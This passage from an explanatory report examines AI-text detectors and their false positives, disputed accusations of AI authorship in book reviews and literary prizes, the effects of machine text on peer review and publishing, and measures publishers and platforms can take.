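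Many of those detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them as machine-written, and the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

The best commercial detectors no longer rely only on how predictable a text is. Pangram correctly classified the old conference reviews as human-written, which is encouraging because many people in that international field write English as a second language. Pangram could still be biased against non-native writers, since Saha and colleagues didn't report results by native language, and experienced researchers may write more fluently than exam candidates.

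Even if a detector is unbiased on their unaided writing, non-native writers are still at risk because they have more reason to use a model for translation or corrections. In further tests by Saha and colleagues, reviews translated by a language model were also sometimes labelled AI-generated. Small corrections like those suggested by the writing assistant Grammarly didn't cause this problem.

Detectors make similar errors with student essays. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test of the detector Turnitin on 81 human, machine-written and mixed essays. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays. It often overestimated the machine's share of mixed essays in which a model had written 15 to 40% of the words, and consistently underestimated it when the model had written 70% or more. Its scores could therefore understate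 the difference between a student who took a few paragraphs from a chatbot and one who took nearly everything.

Turnitin says it aims for a false positive rate below 1% and doesn't report scores under 20%. At a rate of 0.5%, a university that checked 20,000 honest essays a year would still flag about 100 of them.

In 2023, Turnitin flagged a University of California, Davis student's summary of a Supreme Court case as machine-written. Rolling Stone reported that the university cleared her after an investigation of more than two weeks, but that she still expected to have to declare the investigation when she applied to law school.

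### Book reviews that blame a machine

Ordinary readers make accusations too, usually without a detector. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. A language model scored each review for how strongly it suggested a machine had written the book, and 38 reviews, or 4.4%, passed the threshold. Two of those 38 turned out, on closer reading, not to mention AI authorship.

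Of the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI, 13 (35%) expressed suspicion that the book was machine-written. The share was no higher than 6% in any other category. This may be partly because more of the books about AI really are machine-written, since several were self-published guides to making money with ChatGPT. But reviewers also seem more likely to suspect AI when a book is about AI. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, gardening or self-help.

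Seven of the 36 genuine accusations included no evidence. Eight were based on prose style and seven on shallow content. Four reviewers took poor writing, such as bad grammar, as a sign of machine authorship, although the practised readers of news articles had learned to associate grammatical errors with people.

Two accusations were certainly false, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. "AI-generated" seems to have become a general insult for dull writing. The total number of false accusations is unknown because the study could not establish who wrote the newer books.

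Some reviewers had better evidence. Three said the author didn't seem to exist, and four pointed to things like AI-generated pictures in the book. Sometimes several readers of the same book made such claims independently. A shop could use such agreement to decide which books to investigate, since it can check whether an author exists. Agreement about style is weaker evidence, because readers can share mistaken assumptions.

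Accusations of machine writing didn't visibly hurt book sales. Books with at least one review that raised the suspicion had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that chance could explain. However, every book in the sample was already a bestseller, and an unknown author whose first few reviews contain the accusation may never become one.

### Two prizes and a detector

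In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that The Atlantic then had Pangram examine all the winning stories since 2012. Pangram concluded that Nazir's story and those by two other writers involved at least some AI.

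The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped files, notes and outlines, and concluded that the winners hadn't used AI. *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (Repeating Islands, 2026) reports that the foundation then named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries. By then, Granta had ended its partnership with the prize.

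A detector with a very low false positive rate can still produce a false accusation when someone runs it on many texts. There are five regional winners a year, so The Atlantic's scan covered about 75 stories. Epoch AI's test was compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6% for Pangram. At that rate, the chance of at least one false flag among 75 human stories would be

1 − 0.994^75 ≈ 36%

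If the detector's errors were independent, the chance of three false flags would be about 1%. But the errors may not be independent, and the false-positive rate could be higher for the kinds of prose that win this prize. The number of flags also can't show whether a particular author used AI. Drafts and dated files are better evidence, although people can fake those too.

A similar dispute followed in October, when The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classified all of "The Blue Fighter" as AI-generated, apart from a quotation from another author's poem. The story had just won Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe the Caine Prize for African Writing. In *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, Mutsaka (2026) reports that Kundizeza denied using AI and suggested that detection technology was biased against people writing about their own cultures. The trustees confirmed the award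 on November 11 after a month's review, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page.

Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, describes a wider debate about whether accusations of AI writing unfairly target Black authors. Kejera argues that detectors are biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. Liang and colleagues' results make the concern reasonable, but they come from exam essays and older detectors, so they are weak evidence about Pangram and literary fiction. A simple, direct test would be to run current detectors on African and Caribbean stories published before 2022 and compare the false positive rate with that for British and American stories of the same period.

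### Writing under the threat of detection

The threat of a detector may also change how people write. In Tabach's experiment with 21 writers, described earlier, judges thought the warned writers' pieces were human-written 54% of the time. But one warned writer hadn't used the chatbot, and excluding that person's two pieces lowers the figure to about 52%.

Tabach treated each of the 1,999 choices as independent when testing whether the result could be luck. But the same 41 pieces appeared repeatedly, so a fairer test would treat the writers as the sample. With 12 warned writers and nine others, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

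The warning may have changed how much effort writers made more than it changed what they wrote. Warned writers typically spent about two minutes longer on each piece, and several wrote at least one without the chatbot, which no unwarned writer did. If a larger experiment confirms this, announcing a detector could discourage some people from using AI even if the detector is unreliable. But honest writers would also spend time worrying about how human they sound. The experiment could not measure this because every group had a chatbot.

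### Measured and suspected harms

Machine text now has measurable effects on peer review, which works best when several readers notice different problems. Gusev counted the criticisms that two reviews of the same paper shared, as a percentage of the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. In 2026, a third review raised an average of 6.12 problems that the first two had missed, and in 2027 that fell to 5.46.

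Two reviews that the detector MELD flagged for AI use overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. In a separate test, polishing alone raised overlap by less than one point, so similar wording doesn't explain the whole difference. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Those reviewers may have used AI in ways MELD missed, or something else may have changed. Authors seem to be getting less varied criticism, and AI is a likely but unproven cause.

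The web as a whole may also be getting more uniform. A study quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026) estimated that 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. It found evidence that the spread of such text makes the web's content less varied and its tone more positive. Although the public expects worse, the study didn't find significant evidence that such text makes the web less accurate or its style less varied, but this doesn't rule out either effect.

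Editors and moderators have more text to handle. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, and research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. More than half of the new titles in 2025 contained AI text. Not all of this growth comes from language models, since machine learning was already attracting more researchers. But someone still has to read the extra papers, and the effort needed to write a paper has fallen much faster than the effort needed to read one carefully.

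There is less evidence on spam and covert persuasion. Text generators clearly make it easier for one person to pose as hundreds of customers or voters, and a moderator who judges each comment separately may not notice. How often this succeeds is much harder to measure, because nobody discovers the most successful campaigns. Russell and colleagues found that the share of opinion articles in three leading newspapers flagged as at least partly machine-written rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. They worry about persuasion, but they didn't test whether those articles changed anyone's mind. Most of the flagged articles mixed human and machine writing, and many were by prominent guest authors who may have wanted help with the wording.

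Trust can fall even when the text is good. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted others less after learning of their AI use. It also describes a "replicant effect", in which people distrust apparently machine-written text mainly when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and machine writing. If this holds outside the laboratory, a fairly small amount of machine text on a site could make readers suspicious of everyone who writes there.

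People can also dismiss genuine text as fake, as some Amazon reviewers of older books certainly have, though with little at stake. The more serious fear is that a politician could disown an embarrassing letter by calling it AI-generated, and enough people would believe it. This is plausible, since ordinary readers can't tell machine text from human text, but the studies described here don't measure how often it happens or how well it works.

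### Accuracy, accountability and origin

Some people argue that the origin of a text matters less than whether it is accurate and whether someone takes responsibility for it. An invented quotation misleads readers whether a person or a machine made it up. The European exemption for articles that an editor has properly checked follows the same reasoning.

In a newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human, and found false or unsupported claims in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. The difference may partly come from the kinds of newspapers that publish AI-generated articles.

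But articles labelled human-written were far more common. If those rates held for the whole sample, about 2.1% of all articles would be AI-generated and contain a false claim, and 4.5% would be human-written and contain one. The 4.5% figure is rough because it depends on only five articles. On these estimates, an editor who checked only the fully AI-generated articles would miss about two thirds of the faulty articles in these two groups. It seems reasonable to check articles flagged as AI-generated first, as long as the others are checked too.

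The ICML experiment had a similar result. The organisers randomly moved some papers from the permissive rule to the complete ban, and this made almost no difference to the papers' scores or chances of acceptance. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and the supervising researchers rated them very slightly higher. The ban clearly reduced AI use, but many reviewers ignored it, so the experiment can't show what would happen if every reviewer obeyed.

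The origin of a text matters more when readers want something only a person can provide, because even an accurate text can then cheat them. Russell and colleagues found AI-generated replies in "Dear Annie", an American advice column. The advice may have been sensible, but people write to such a column expecting a person to read their letter. Similarly, a literary prize exists to reward a writer, a student's essay is supposed to show what the student can do, and three peer reviews are more useful than one only if the reviewers think independently.

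### What publishers and platforms can do

Rules that require people to disclose their use of AI are easy to introduce, and breaking one is a clearer offence than writing in a suspicious style. But they depend on honesty. Almost none of the flagged newspaper articles carried a disclosure, and 36.5% of the ICML reviewers who were allowed limited help admitted using a model in a forbidden way. Readers also trust people less when they disclose AI use, while those who stay silent are rarely caught. A rule works better if it requires specific details. "A model translated this article and an editor checked it" is more informative than "AI-assisted", which could describe almost any use.

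The Caine Prize now requires publishers to submit an AI declaration for every story entered for its 2027 award, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). Generated text is ineligible even if someone has rewritten it, but spelling and grammar tools are allowed. The organisers also need a writer's consent before running a story through a detector. Asking for consent is fairer to writers than letting them learn about a scan from a magazine, though the prize will have to decide what to do when someone refuses.

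Checking sources works whether or not a model wrote the text, and it can show that a claim is false, which no detector can do. It takes skilled people's time, so it best suits texts that matter. The Commonwealth Foundation could examine the drafts of five regional winners, but not of all 7,806 entrants. Prize organizers could tell all entrants at the start to keep their drafts, then ask only the finalists for them.

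Platforms can reduce the volume of text directly by limiting how much each account publishes. Since September 2023, Amazon has generally let authors self-publish at most three new books a day, which hardly affects anyone who writes their own. Platforms can enforce such a limit without falsely accusing anyone, and it keeps working as models improve. But spammers can get around it by opening more accounts, so the platform must also make new accounts costly or verify who is behind them.

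ICML required many authors to review other people's papers, and when 398 of these reviewers broke its complete ban on using AI in reviews, it rejected 497 papers they had submitted. The organisers could justify such a harsh penalty because the hidden phrases they used to detect violations made a false positive extremely unlikely. If they had used a detector that wrongly flagged even one honest reviewer in a thousand, they would have punished dozens of innocent people.

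Readers and editors can also rely on authors they know. In the three leading newspapers, Pangram flagged fewer than 0.5% of articles by veteran opinion columnists, while guest articles by politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. A columnist has a reputation to lose and an editor who would notice a sudden change of style. A byline alone isn't enough, since the Argonaut, a site in the audit, published only machine-written articles under the names of invented reporters. And if editors accept work only from people they already know, it becomes harder for new writers to get published, including many who write in a second language and already have the most to fear from a detector.
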